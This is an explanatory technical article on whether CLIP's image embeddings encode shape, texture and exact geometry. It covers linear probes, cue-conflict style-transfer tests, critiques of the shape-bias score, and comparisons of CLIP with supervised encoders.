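# Shape, texture and geometry in CLIP's image embeddings

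## What shape, texture and a linear probe mean

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It converts an image and a piece of text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) of the same length, then compares the vectors to score how well the image and text match. The part that processes images is called the image encoder. Developers have used encoders like it to build image search, photo classifiers and the image-processing part of many language models, so it matters which facts about an image can be recovered from its vector.

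CLIP may match a drawing of a square with the caption "a square" even if its image vector doesn't encode that the opposite sides are parallel. An encoder could pick squares out of most collections of pictures from a rough outline with four corners and about equal height and width. When asked what geometry CLIP encodes, researchers often say that it is good at "shape", but they use that word for at least three different things.

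### Three meanings of shape

Much of the literature contrasts shape with texture. Texture is the repeating surface pattern of an object or region, such as fur, brick or bark, and it remains when the parts of a picture are rearranged. A photograph of a cat contains both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, and either is usually enough to identify the animal. Experimenters therefore build pictures in which outline and texture indicate different objects, and record which one determines the network's answer. Ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, lean towards texture on this test, and CLIP does so less. The test measures a relative preference, so a network can favour outline over texture and still represent the outline crudely.

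Shape can also mean the arrangement of parts. Local shape is the contours and parts visible within a small region of the image, while global shape is the overall outline and arrangement of an object's parts across the whole image. An encoder that only detected which parts were present would label both a bicycle and a heap of its wheels, frame and handlebar "bicycle". Because a cat's ears and paws are local shape, an encoder could prefer shape to texture by relying on them alone.

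The strictest meaning covers exact relations between lines and points. Two segments with directions $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ are parallel when $x_1 y_2 - x_2 y_1 = 0$ and perpendicular when $x_1 x_2 + y_1 y_2 = 0$. Three points A, B and C are collinear (they lie on one line) when the segments AB and AC are parallel. A segment that runs 8 units right and 2 up is parallel to one that runs 4 right and 1 up, since $8 \cdot 1 - 4 \cdot 2 = 0$. Raising the end of the shorter segment by one unit changes the expression to $8 \cdot 2 - 4 \cdot 2 = 8$, so the segments are no longer parallel, although the drawing looks much the same. *NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,500 elementary geometry problems, classifies questions about parallel and perpendicular lines as "unstable" because a minimal change to the input can flip the answer.

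CLIP retrieval can match the coarse shape in a query but miss the exact shape. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) counted which wrong shapes were retrieved when a text query specified a shape and a colour. The errors clustered on a few pairs, most often pentagons and hexagons, but also stars and triangles, and squares and hexagons. A pentagon and a hexagon have nearly the same outline but differ in the number of sides and the size of the angles. The experiment doesn't show whether the image vectors of the two figures are almost identical or differ in a way that the vectors for the words "pentagon" and "hexagon" don't capture. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how CLIP produces its vectors.

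### How CLIP turns a picture into a vector

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs, with $N = 32{,}768$. The image encoder produces a vector $u_i$ for each picture and the text encoder a vector $v_j$ for each caption, both scaled to length 1, so that their product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing by a learned number $\tau$, the temperature, gives the score

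$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\tau},$$

and training minimises the contrastive loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for picture $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of choosing the right picture for caption $i$. The loss falls as both approach 1. Because the temperature is small, small differences in angle change these probabilities a lot. At $\tau = 0.01$, a caption with cosine 0.30 is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as one with cosine 0.25.

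During training, a picture of a kite over a beach has to score higher with its own caption than with 32,767 others. Nearly all of those are about something else, so recognizing the kite and the beach is enough. The loss would directly push the encoder to represent parallel edges only if captions in the same batch differed on that point, and people seldom write such captions. The encoder could still learn this information as a by-product of telling kites from flags, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

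Radford and colleagues trained several image encoders. Work on geometry often uses ViT-B/32, a vision transformer of the "Base" size with patches 32 pixels wide. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design. The encoder cuts a picture of height $H$ and width $W$ into squares of side $P$, which makes $HW/P^2$ patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with $P = 32$ gives a 7 by 7 grid, or 49 patches. Each patch holds $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ colour values, which a linear map reduces to 768 numbers. The encoder then adds a learned position vector to each patch. These vectors initially contain nothing about the two-dimensional layout of the grid, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

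The encoder adds one more vector to the 49, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and is used to collect a summary. All 50 vectors then pass through twelve layers, and in each layer every token can draw on every other through a mechanism called attention. The output is one class token and 49 patch tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers. A patch token is the vector the encoder computes for one small square of the image, though by the last layer it also contains information from other squares.

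CLIP projects the class token's final 768 numbers down to 512. This shorter vector, the pooled embedding, is the summary of the whole image that CLIP compares with captions. All 50 tokens together contain 38,400 numbers, 75 times as many as the pooled embedding. In a square 100 pixels wide, the top side crosses at least four patches and the bottom side runs through others, so no single patch contains the evidence that the two are parallel. Attention has to combine that evidence from several tokens, and the result then has to get through the class token and the projection before any caption can match it.

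It also makes the phrase "CLIP's embedding" ambiguous. Radford and colleagues tested simple classifiers on the 768 numbers before the projection, while Abdullaeva and colleagues used all 38,400. A property might be easy to recover from the 38,400 numbers but absent from the 512 that CLIP compares with captions.

CLIP can label a picture without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a description for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog", computes the text vectors, and chooses the class whose vector is closest to the pooled embedding. The wording of the descriptions affects the result. *CLIP → SigLIP 2* (Xia and Liu, 2026), a set of lecture slides on this family of models, gives the example of "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. It cites an average gain of almost five percentage points over 36 datasets from better phrasing and from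 averaging several phrasings.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, make the mathematical form of zero-shot classification explicit. The score for a class is $w \cdot z$, where $z$ is the image embedding and $w$ is the vector of the class description. This is a linear classifier, a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$, with weights from the text encoder. A classifier of the same form can also get its weights from another source.

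### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on an encoder's output to test whether a property can be read from it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method. If $h$ is the vector under test, the probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

which converts one weighted sum per class into probabilities. For a yes-or-no property this reduces to $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, using pictures whose right answer the researcher knows.

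If an encoder outputs just three numbers per image, training a linear probe on its outputs for four drawings of quadrilaterals might give $w = (0, 10, 0)$ and $b = -4.5$.

| Drawing | Opposite sides parallel? | Vector $h$ | $w \cdot h + b$ | Probability of "parallel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (5, 0.6, 1) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| B | yes | (4, 0.9, 2) | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| C | no | (5, 0.1, 1) | −3.5 | 0.03 |
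| D | no | (4, 0.3, 2) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The probe classifies all four correctly, even though the vectors of A and C are almost the same, with a cosine of 0.995, because the first number dominates both. A method based on overall similarity would treat these two drawings as near duplicates, but the probe uses the one small number in which they differ.

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers and insisted that a probe must never influence the model it measures. The comparison holds when the encoder is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the probe trains. Some researchers also report results for a fine-tuned encoder, whose weights they train along with the probe. Those results instead measure how well the encoder can perform after extra training on the task.

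A linear probe is restricted to weighted sums because a sufficiently flexible classifier can extract anything that is in the picture, even from the raw pixels. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) calls this "decoding from the retina", a term from neuroscience. Retinal signals may be enough to work out which object a person is looking at, but that doesn't mean the retina recognises objects. Later layers can't add information about the picture that earlier ones lacked, but they can make it easier to extract, and a linear probe measures how easy it is. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 99% of test photographs when reading the input pixels and 31% when reading the last block of layers.

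Probe scores still need a baseline. In the same paper, untrained layers with random weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2% in a small network for handwritten digits. A high score on a geometric property may therefore be partly due to the architecture rather than to what CLIP learned from its captions.

### What a high probe score leaves open

A model may not use a property that a probe can decode from its vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, attributes this to training the probe separately from the model, without regard to the model's original task. A good probe score shows that the vectors correlate with the property, but not whether the model's predictions depend on it. In the toy example, let the text vector for "a square" be $(1, 0, 0.2)$. Drawings A and C then both score 5.2 before rescaling. The probe separates them by their second number,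 which has no effect on the match.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found direct evidence of such a gap in a vision transformer that counts the objects in a picture. Probes could accurately decode the count from the final-layer tokens of patches containing objects, but intervening on those tokens did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes could barely decode the count from the object tokens, but intervening on them did affect the answer. So a poor probe score doesn't prove that the model isn't using a token.

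The other limit is that a probe finds whatever separates its training pictures, which may not be the property it is named for. Suppose the drawings with parallel sides in the toy example also had longer lines, and the second number tracked the total amount of ink. The probe would score just as well, even on new drawings from the same source, but it would fail if all the drawings had the same amount of ink.

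Part of this danger is memorisation. A linear classifier on 768 numbers can fit any labelling of up to 769 pictures, barring coincidences in their positions. Testing on new pictures guards against that. Belinkov describes a further check by Hewitt and Liang, who retrain the probe on randomised labels and subtract that score from its score on the real task. Linear probes tend to do well on this check. But neither check detects the problem with the ink, because the ink goes with the right answer throughout the dataset.

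A probe's dependence on the kind of pictures it was trained on shows up only when it is tested on pictures of a different kind. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier on CLIP's features to ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points over zero-shot classification, but average accuracy fell slightly on other collections with the same classes and a different look. Abdullaeva and colleagues found a much larger drop in geometry. They trained a probe together with its encoder on complete diagrams, and when the test diagrams showed only the points, its accuracy fell from 97% to about 58% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives roughly 50%.

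### Encoders trained in other ways

To find out which of CLIP's properties come from its captions, researchers run the same tests on encoders trained with other objectives. Supervised encoders learn from a fixed list of labels; Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs on up to 303 million photographs in 18,000 classes. Self-supervised encoders use neither labels nor captions. In DINOv2, one network learns to reproduce the output that a slowly updated copy of itself gives for a different view of the same picture. MAE (masked autoencoder) hides most of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct them. SigLIP keeps CLIP's captions and two encoders, but instead of matching images to captions within a batch, it makes a separate yes-or-no decision on every image-text pair. According to Xia and Liu, SigLIP 2 adds captioning and localisation tasks and, in the last fifth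 of training, two objectives that strengthen the patch tokens.

The training objective can change what a probe finds even when the encoders are the same size and trained on the same images. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to predict the location of landmarks from the encoder's output. Among encoders with 300 million parameters, the probe explained 70% of the variation in location for one trained on captions as CLIP is, 26% for one trained with DINOv2's loss and 11% for a masked autoencoder. The captioned encoder had also trained more than six times as long, which may account for part of the gap. Location is also a favourable case for captions, since people who post a photograph of a landmark often write where it is but have much less reason to mention geometric details such as parallel edges.

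## Cue-conflict images: the test that found a texture bias in ImageNet networks

One way to test whether a network recognises a cat by its outline or its fur is to remove the fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reduced 160 photographs of objects to black silhouettes and to line drawings of their edges. Four networks trained on ImageNet recognised far fewer of these than people did. But a line drawing looks very different from the images in ImageNet, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. To avoid this problem, the researchers made cue-conflict images, which keep much of the look of a photograph but combine the shape of one object class with the texture of another.

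### How style transfer puts elephant skin on a cat

They made the images by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, developed it to render photographs in the manner of famous paintings. It relies on a convolutional network, a type of image classifier that slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the picture. Let $F_{ik}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ when the network processes the new image, and $P_{ik}$ the response when it processes the photograph of the cat. The content loss

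$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}(F_{ik}-P_{ik})^2$$

is small only when the same filters respond in the same places, so it holds the new image to the cat's layout.

For the elephant skin the method uses the Gram matrix,

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk},$$

which measures how strongly filters $i$ and $j$ respond together, added up over all positions. Suppose two filters both give the responses (1, 0, 2, 0) at four positions. Then $G_{12} = 1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 2 = 5$. If both sets of responses move to (0, 2, 0, 1), the sum is still 5. If only the second filter's responses move, to (0, 1, 0, 2), it drops to 0. The Gram matrix records which features occur together and discards where they occur, so it describes a surface pattern that survives rearrangement.

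The style loss $L_{\text{style}}$ is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of the new image and the elephant skin, scaled and added up over several layers. The algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}.$$

Gatys and colleagues pointed out that usually no image satisfies both terms exactly, so the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ sets a compromise. The separation of content and style is also imperfect because the Gram matrix captures sizeable fragments of the style image, including contours, in deeper layers, where each position covers a larger part of the picture.

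### The test and its result

The pictures came from 16 classes: animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and other objects (knife, bottle, oven, chair, keyboard and clock). Ten photographs per class, each showing a single object on a white background, supplied the shapes, and three pictures per class supplied the textures. Animal textures were patches of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no characteristic surface, so Geirhos and colleagues used photographs crowded with copies of the object, such as bottles or clocks. They kept only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly, because a texture can't conflict with a shape if the network doesn't recognise the texture on its own.

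The 160 shapes and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. The experimenters generated 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class. They excluded from their analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same class.

Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The experimenters told them to choose the category they saw and said there was no right or wrong answer. The networks normally choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the experimenters mapped those classes onto the same 16 categories, counting "tabby cat" as "cat", for example.

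One picture combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71% probability of being a tabby cat, but gave the combined image a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant. Over the whole set, when people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure for ImageNet classifiers was much lower: 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

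The human figure is less reliable than it looks. In a control experiment, ten other people were told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture class, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find shape extremely difficult to ignore. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) calculated from the same data that these participants had named the texture class correctly only 14.2% of the time, where guessing gives 6.25%. Perhaps they couldn't tell what many of the textures were. The response icons were also silhouettes, which may have steered unsure participants towards shape, according to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025).

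### What the shape-bias score counts

The percentages above are shape-bias scores. With $N_{\text{shape}}$ answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ answers that match the texture,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Suppose a network gives 180 shape answers, 620 texture answers and 480 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is $180/800 = 22.5\%$, close to ResNet-50's. The 480 other answers don't affect the score, even though they make up more than a third of the total. That proportion is realistic. A ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained named the shape on 11.7% of the images, the texture on 48.4% and neither on about 40%.

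Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the ratio with a simple comparison. One network names the shape on 8% of the images and the texture on 2%. Another names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. Then

$$\frac{8}{8+2}=\frac{80}{80+20}=0.8,$$

so both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second recognises ten times as many shapes and ten times as many textures. The score can also rise when nothing improves. If the network with 180 shape answers loses 440 of its 620 texture answers and gives wrong answers in their place, its shape bias climbs from 22.5% to 50% without one more recognised shape.

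The shape-bias ratio can mean little when most answers are wrong, as an early study supporting the texture finding shows. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, used a cruder kind of cue conflict. They filled 40 object silhouettes with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The top answer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, matched the shape for five pictures, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. The formula still gives a shape bias of 56%. People in pilot tests readily named all the shapes.

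The test is still used despite this weakness. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a network partly to imitate another that had learned from event cameras, which register only changes in brightness. The first network's cue-conflict score moved closer to the human one. They describe this as a shift in preference towards shape and don't claim that the network relies less on texture.

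### Shape answers can come from local contours

Baker and colleagues also tested what kind of shape information a network uses when it classifies by shape. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, cut each into parts and rearranged the parts. This kept most of the local contours but destroyed the global shape. VGG-19 still ranked the correct label among its five most probable answers for five of the six. People who saw the scrambled pictures for one second correctly named 23% of them.

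Baker and colleagues also tried the reverse manipulation, giving the silhouettes a saw-toothed border while keeping their global shape. This reversed the result. The network's top five labels included the correct one for none of the six silhouettes, while people recognised 92% in one second.

Six pictures is a small sample, and a jagged border adds a pattern of its own. The network's predictions for these pictures included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, which suggests that it responded to the teeth as if they were curly fur, so the drop may not come entirely from the loss of the original contours. The scrambling result doesn't have this problem. It means that an answer counted as "shape" in a cue-conflict test may depend on local shape, such as the claw of a hammer, and not on how the parts are arranged.

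### What training on stylised images changed

A texture bias could come from the design of convolutional networks or from their training data. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to redraw every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a pool of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, an object's texture no longer indicates its class. They used a different style-transfer method for the test images, so that a network couldn't do well on the test just by learning one method's artefacts. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures reached a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the originals.

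They also trained BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that use only small patches of the image. With patches nine pixels wide, a BagNet had the right class among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When both were trained and tested on stylised pictures, the same BagNet design reached 10% and the full ResNet-50 reached 79%. Small patches are therefore enough to classify most ordinary ImageNet photographs, so training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn global shape.

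Geirhos and colleagues also reported practical gains, which they attributed to shape. Training a ResNet-50 on both collections and then fine-tuning it on ordinary ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7%, and its score on a standard test of locating objects in photographs from 70.7 to 75.1 points. Training on both collections without the fine-tuning cut a measure of errors on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures from 76.7 to 69.3.

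The explanation fits the numbers poorly. A network trained only on stylised pictures scored 77.3 on the corruption measure, slightly worse than the ordinary network. The fine-tuned network had the best accuracy and object detection, but Kim and colleagues measured its shape bias on the cue-conflict images at 22.9%, against 22.2% for a plain ResNet-50.

A direct test by Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, supports the same conclusion. They trained a smaller network first on edge drawings of ImageNet pictures and then on drawings and photographs together. On 400 cue-conflict images it gave 155 shape answers, compared with 63 for a network trained on photographs and 144 for one trained with stylised pictures. It did not consistently improve on corrupted images, but the network trained with stylised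 pictures did. They conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that the shape bias is a by-product.

### Augmentation matters more than objective or architecture

Hermann and colleagues trained networks directly on cue-conflict images, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. On pictures of large letters made up of small letters, where identifying either letter is equally hard in principle, AlexNet learned to identify the large letter faster and from fewer examples. So the design of a convolutional network doesn't prevent it from using shape.

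Hermann and colleagues then looked at data augmentation, the random changes made to training pictures. The standard recipe cuts a random crop covering 8% to 100% of a picture and enlarges it. A small crop of a cat still contains fur but seldom the whole outline. When they replaced random crops with crops from the centre, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series they kept random crops and added colour distortion, blur and noise, then set a minimum crop size of 64%, strengthened the augmentation and trained for longer. Shape bias rose at each step and ended at 62.2%. The share of images on which the network named the shape also rose, from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the gain didn't come only from the network naming the texture less often. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

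The training objective had a smaller effect. SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same picture, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But SimCLR also uses strong augmentation, and a network trained on labels with the same augmentation reached 40.4%. Architecture also had little effect. A ResNet-50 scored 23.2%, and replacing all its convolutions with a form of attention gave 20.2%.

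CLIP and an ImageNet classifier differ in their training images as well as their training objective, so a higher shape bias in CLIP wouldn't by itself show that captions caused it.

Hermann and colleagues also trained linear probes on frozen networks to identify the shape class or the texture class of a cue-conflict image, where chance accuracy is 6.25%. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6%. From ResNet-50's features before averaging over all positions, they identified shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9%. Both networks classify mostly by texture, but their features also contain considerable information about shape. In ResNet-50, shape was harder to decode after averaging. CLIP also condenses many positions into one vector, so its pooled embedding could lose shape information in a similar way.

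### What the pictures themselves get wrong

Style transfer spreads the new texture over the whole picture, including the white background. In an image of a cat with elephant skin, the elephant texture therefore covers far more of the image than the cat does. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that every network's shape bias rose when the background texture was gradually faded out using filled silhouettes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background of the original cue-conflict images raises the shape bias of unchanged networks about as much as training on stylised pictures does. Part of the measured texture bias therefore comes from how much texture the pictures contain.

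Kim and colleagues question whether cue-conflict images separate shape from texture. For each class, they compared how well ImageNet networks recognised the shapes in these images with how well they recognised silhouettes and edge drawings. The cue-conflict shape results correlated with the results for edge drawings but not with those for silhouettes. If style transfer preserved global shape, classes that were easy to recognise as silhouettes should also have been easy in the cue-conflict images. The texture results correlated with both silhouettes and edge drawings, which suggests that the textures contain shape information. For example, a "clock texture" made from a photograph full of clocks contains round outlines and hands.

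The balance between the cues also varies from picture to picture. For example, when a keyboard is given the texture of elephant skin, almost nothing of the keyboard remains visible. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class of cue-conflict images. They named 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures correctly. People can hardly choose a texture they can't identify, so the 96% in the original experiment reflects both which cue people preferred and how easily they could recognize each one.

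Another objection is that the test only accepts answers from 16 classes. Suppose a network's most probable class for an image is "rabbit", followed by "cat" and "dog". Rabbits aren't among the 16 classes, so the test records "cat". If the image has a cat's shape, the network gets credit for a shape it didn't recognise. Averaged over the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks in the study, restricting the classes raised accuracy from 4% to 20% on shapes and from 21% to 30% on textures. The restriction inflates the counts, but it doesn't create the texture bias. A plain ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 19% with the full set of classes and 22% with the restricted one.

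### REFINED-BIAS and its ranking score

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which has 300 images in each of 20 classes. People recognise ten of the classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, mainly by texture. To make a shape image, a program separates the object from its background, blurs the interior to suppress the surface pattern, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object and shuffles them. A person then checks each result.

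People find these images much easier to read. In a study with 66 participants, accuracy was 99% for shapes and 87% for textures. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was also higher. If $P$ is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of people and $P_e$ the rate expected from chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.98 for the new shapes and 0.80 for the new textures, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the cue-conflict images.

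The new score uses the rank of the correct class among all the classes a network knows. If the correct class for image $i$ comes in position $r_i$, the score over $N$ images is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A network that ranks the correct class first, second and fourth on three images scores $(1+0.5+0.25)/3 \approx 0.58$. Kim and colleagues calculate $S$ separately for shape and texture, and also report shape preference, $S_{\text{shape}}/(S_{\text{shape}}+S_{\text{texture}})$. Shape preference is still a ratio, but the two separate scores show how well the network recognises each cue.

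| Network | Shape bias, cue-conflict images | Shape score | Texture score | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised and ordinary pictures | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% |

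The last row shows the problem with the old ratio in a real network. Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with tiny pixel changes chosen to make it fail, raises the cue-conflict score from 22% to 74%. On the new images, however, the adversarially trained network recognises both shape and texture less well than a plain ResNet-50.

The plain ResNet-50 comes out almost exactly balanced, so the strong texture bias found in 2018 depends heavily on the test images. But each image in the new test contains only one cue, so the test measures how well a network recognises shape or texture alone, not which one prevails when both are present. The shape and texture scores also come from different classes, which the experimenters selected because one cue was distinctive. The 50% balance is therefore partly a result of choosing classes of similar difficulty, such as hourglasses for shape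 and strawberries for texture. When the experimenters repeated the analysis on classes without a distinctive cue, shape-oriented training no longer had a statistically significant effect on shape preference.

Some of the original finding holds up on both tests. Training on stylised pictures moves ResNet-50 towards shape on either measure, and networks whose output units each respond to only a small region of the image depend on texture. Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the shape score rose with the width of that region (rank correlation 0.94). They also found a shape preference in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, that mostly did not show up on the cue-conflict images.

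People and networks still differ, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The convolutional networks ranked the right class first on 46% of the new shape images and people were right on 99%, but people chose from a short list while the networks chose among all of ImageNet's classes. The white-on-black drawings also include contours inside the object. A network could recognise a clock by its hands or an hourglass by its narrow neck, so a high shape score is compatible with the reliance on local contours that Baker and colleagues found.

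## The cue-conflict test applied to CLIP

Experimenters run the cue-conflict test on CLIP as zero-shot classification, with one description for each of the 16 categories, so they don't have to map its predictions from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to those categories.

The wording of the descriptions has little effect on CLIP's shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) compared the bare class name, the class name after "a photo of a", and an average over 80 phrasings. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a CLIP encoder of the "Large" size with 14-pixel patches, had a shape bias of 60.2%, 60.2% and 61.0% respectively. Across all the CLIP models in the paper, the wording changed the score by about three percentage points at most.

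They also reported how often the answer matched either cue, which the shape-bias ratio leaves out. ViT-L/14 with 80 phrasings matched one of the cues on 84% of the images, so it named the shape on $0.61 \times 0.84 \approx 51\%$ of them and the texture on 33%. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 named the shape on 15% and the texture on 52%. CLIP therefore has a higher shape bias and also recognises many more shapes, but its shape bias of 61% is still far below the 96% that people reached.

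### Captions and labels on the same architecture

ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50 differ in architecture as well as training, so a fairer comparison keeps the architecture fixed. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compares supervised and CLIP versions of a vision transformer and of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network of similar size. ConvNeXt dates from 2022 and matches the accuracy of transformers. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares 84 CLIP models with 127 models trained without captions.

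The table gives shape-bias scores from the three studies. LAION is an open collection of image-text pairs from the web, and the number after its name is how many pairs it contains. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, with 14 million pictures in about 21,000 classes.

| Architecture | Trained on labels | Trained on captions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22% (ImageNet) | 20–21% (OpenAI's CLIP, 400 million pairs) | Gavrikov and colleagues |
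| ConvNeXt-B | 12 points lower than with captions (ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet) | slightly under 46% (OpenCLIP, LAION-400M) | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | about 39% (ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet) | 46% (OpenCLIP, LAION-400M) | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | 45% (ImageNet-21K) | – | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | – | 63% (LAION-80M) | Tu and colleagues |
| ViT-L/14 | – | 54% (LAION-80M) | Tu and colleagues |
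| ViT-L/14 | – | 60–61% (OpenAI's CLIP, 400 million pairs) | Gavrikov and colleagues |

When architectures are matched, the advantage of captions is much smaller than the jump from 22% to 61%. For ViT-B/16, it is seven points over the supervised model that Vishniakov and colleagues used, but only about one point over the one that Gavrikov and colleagues tested. The second comparison uses results from two different studies.

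The CLIP version of ResNet-50, scored with 80 phrasings, named the shape on 15% of the images, the same as the ImageNet version. It named the texture on 62%, ten points more than the ImageNet version. Learning from 400 million captioned pictures therefore improved this network's recognition of textures in the cue-conflict images, but not its recognition of shapes.

Tu and colleagues nevertheless report that CLIP models with convolutional encoders are clearly shape-biased, and the ConvNeXt row agrees. The studies probably disagree because "convolutional" covers very different networks. The two low scores in Gavrikov and colleagues' results, 20–21% for ResNet-50 and 25% for ResNet-101, are for encoders based on a 2015 design. ConvNeXt models score much higher, and at the largest size Vishniakov and colleagues tested, the ConvNeXt CLIP model scored almost ten points above the matching transformer.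 The ResNets and ConvNeXts were also trained on different datasets, so design may not explain the whole gap.

### Larger models and smaller patches

Model size has no consistent effect on shape bias. Vishniakov and colleagues found that shape bias rose strongly with scale, but their larger CLIP models had trained on two billion pairs and their base models on 400 million, so model size and data grew together. Tu and colleagues compared two models that had both trained on LAION-80M, and the larger one, ViT-L/14, had a shape bias nine points lower than ViT-B/32. Gavrikov and colleagues saw a similar drop in the EVA-CLIP family, from 66% at about five billion parameters to 58% at eight billion, even though the larger model's answers matched either the shape or the texture slightly more often.

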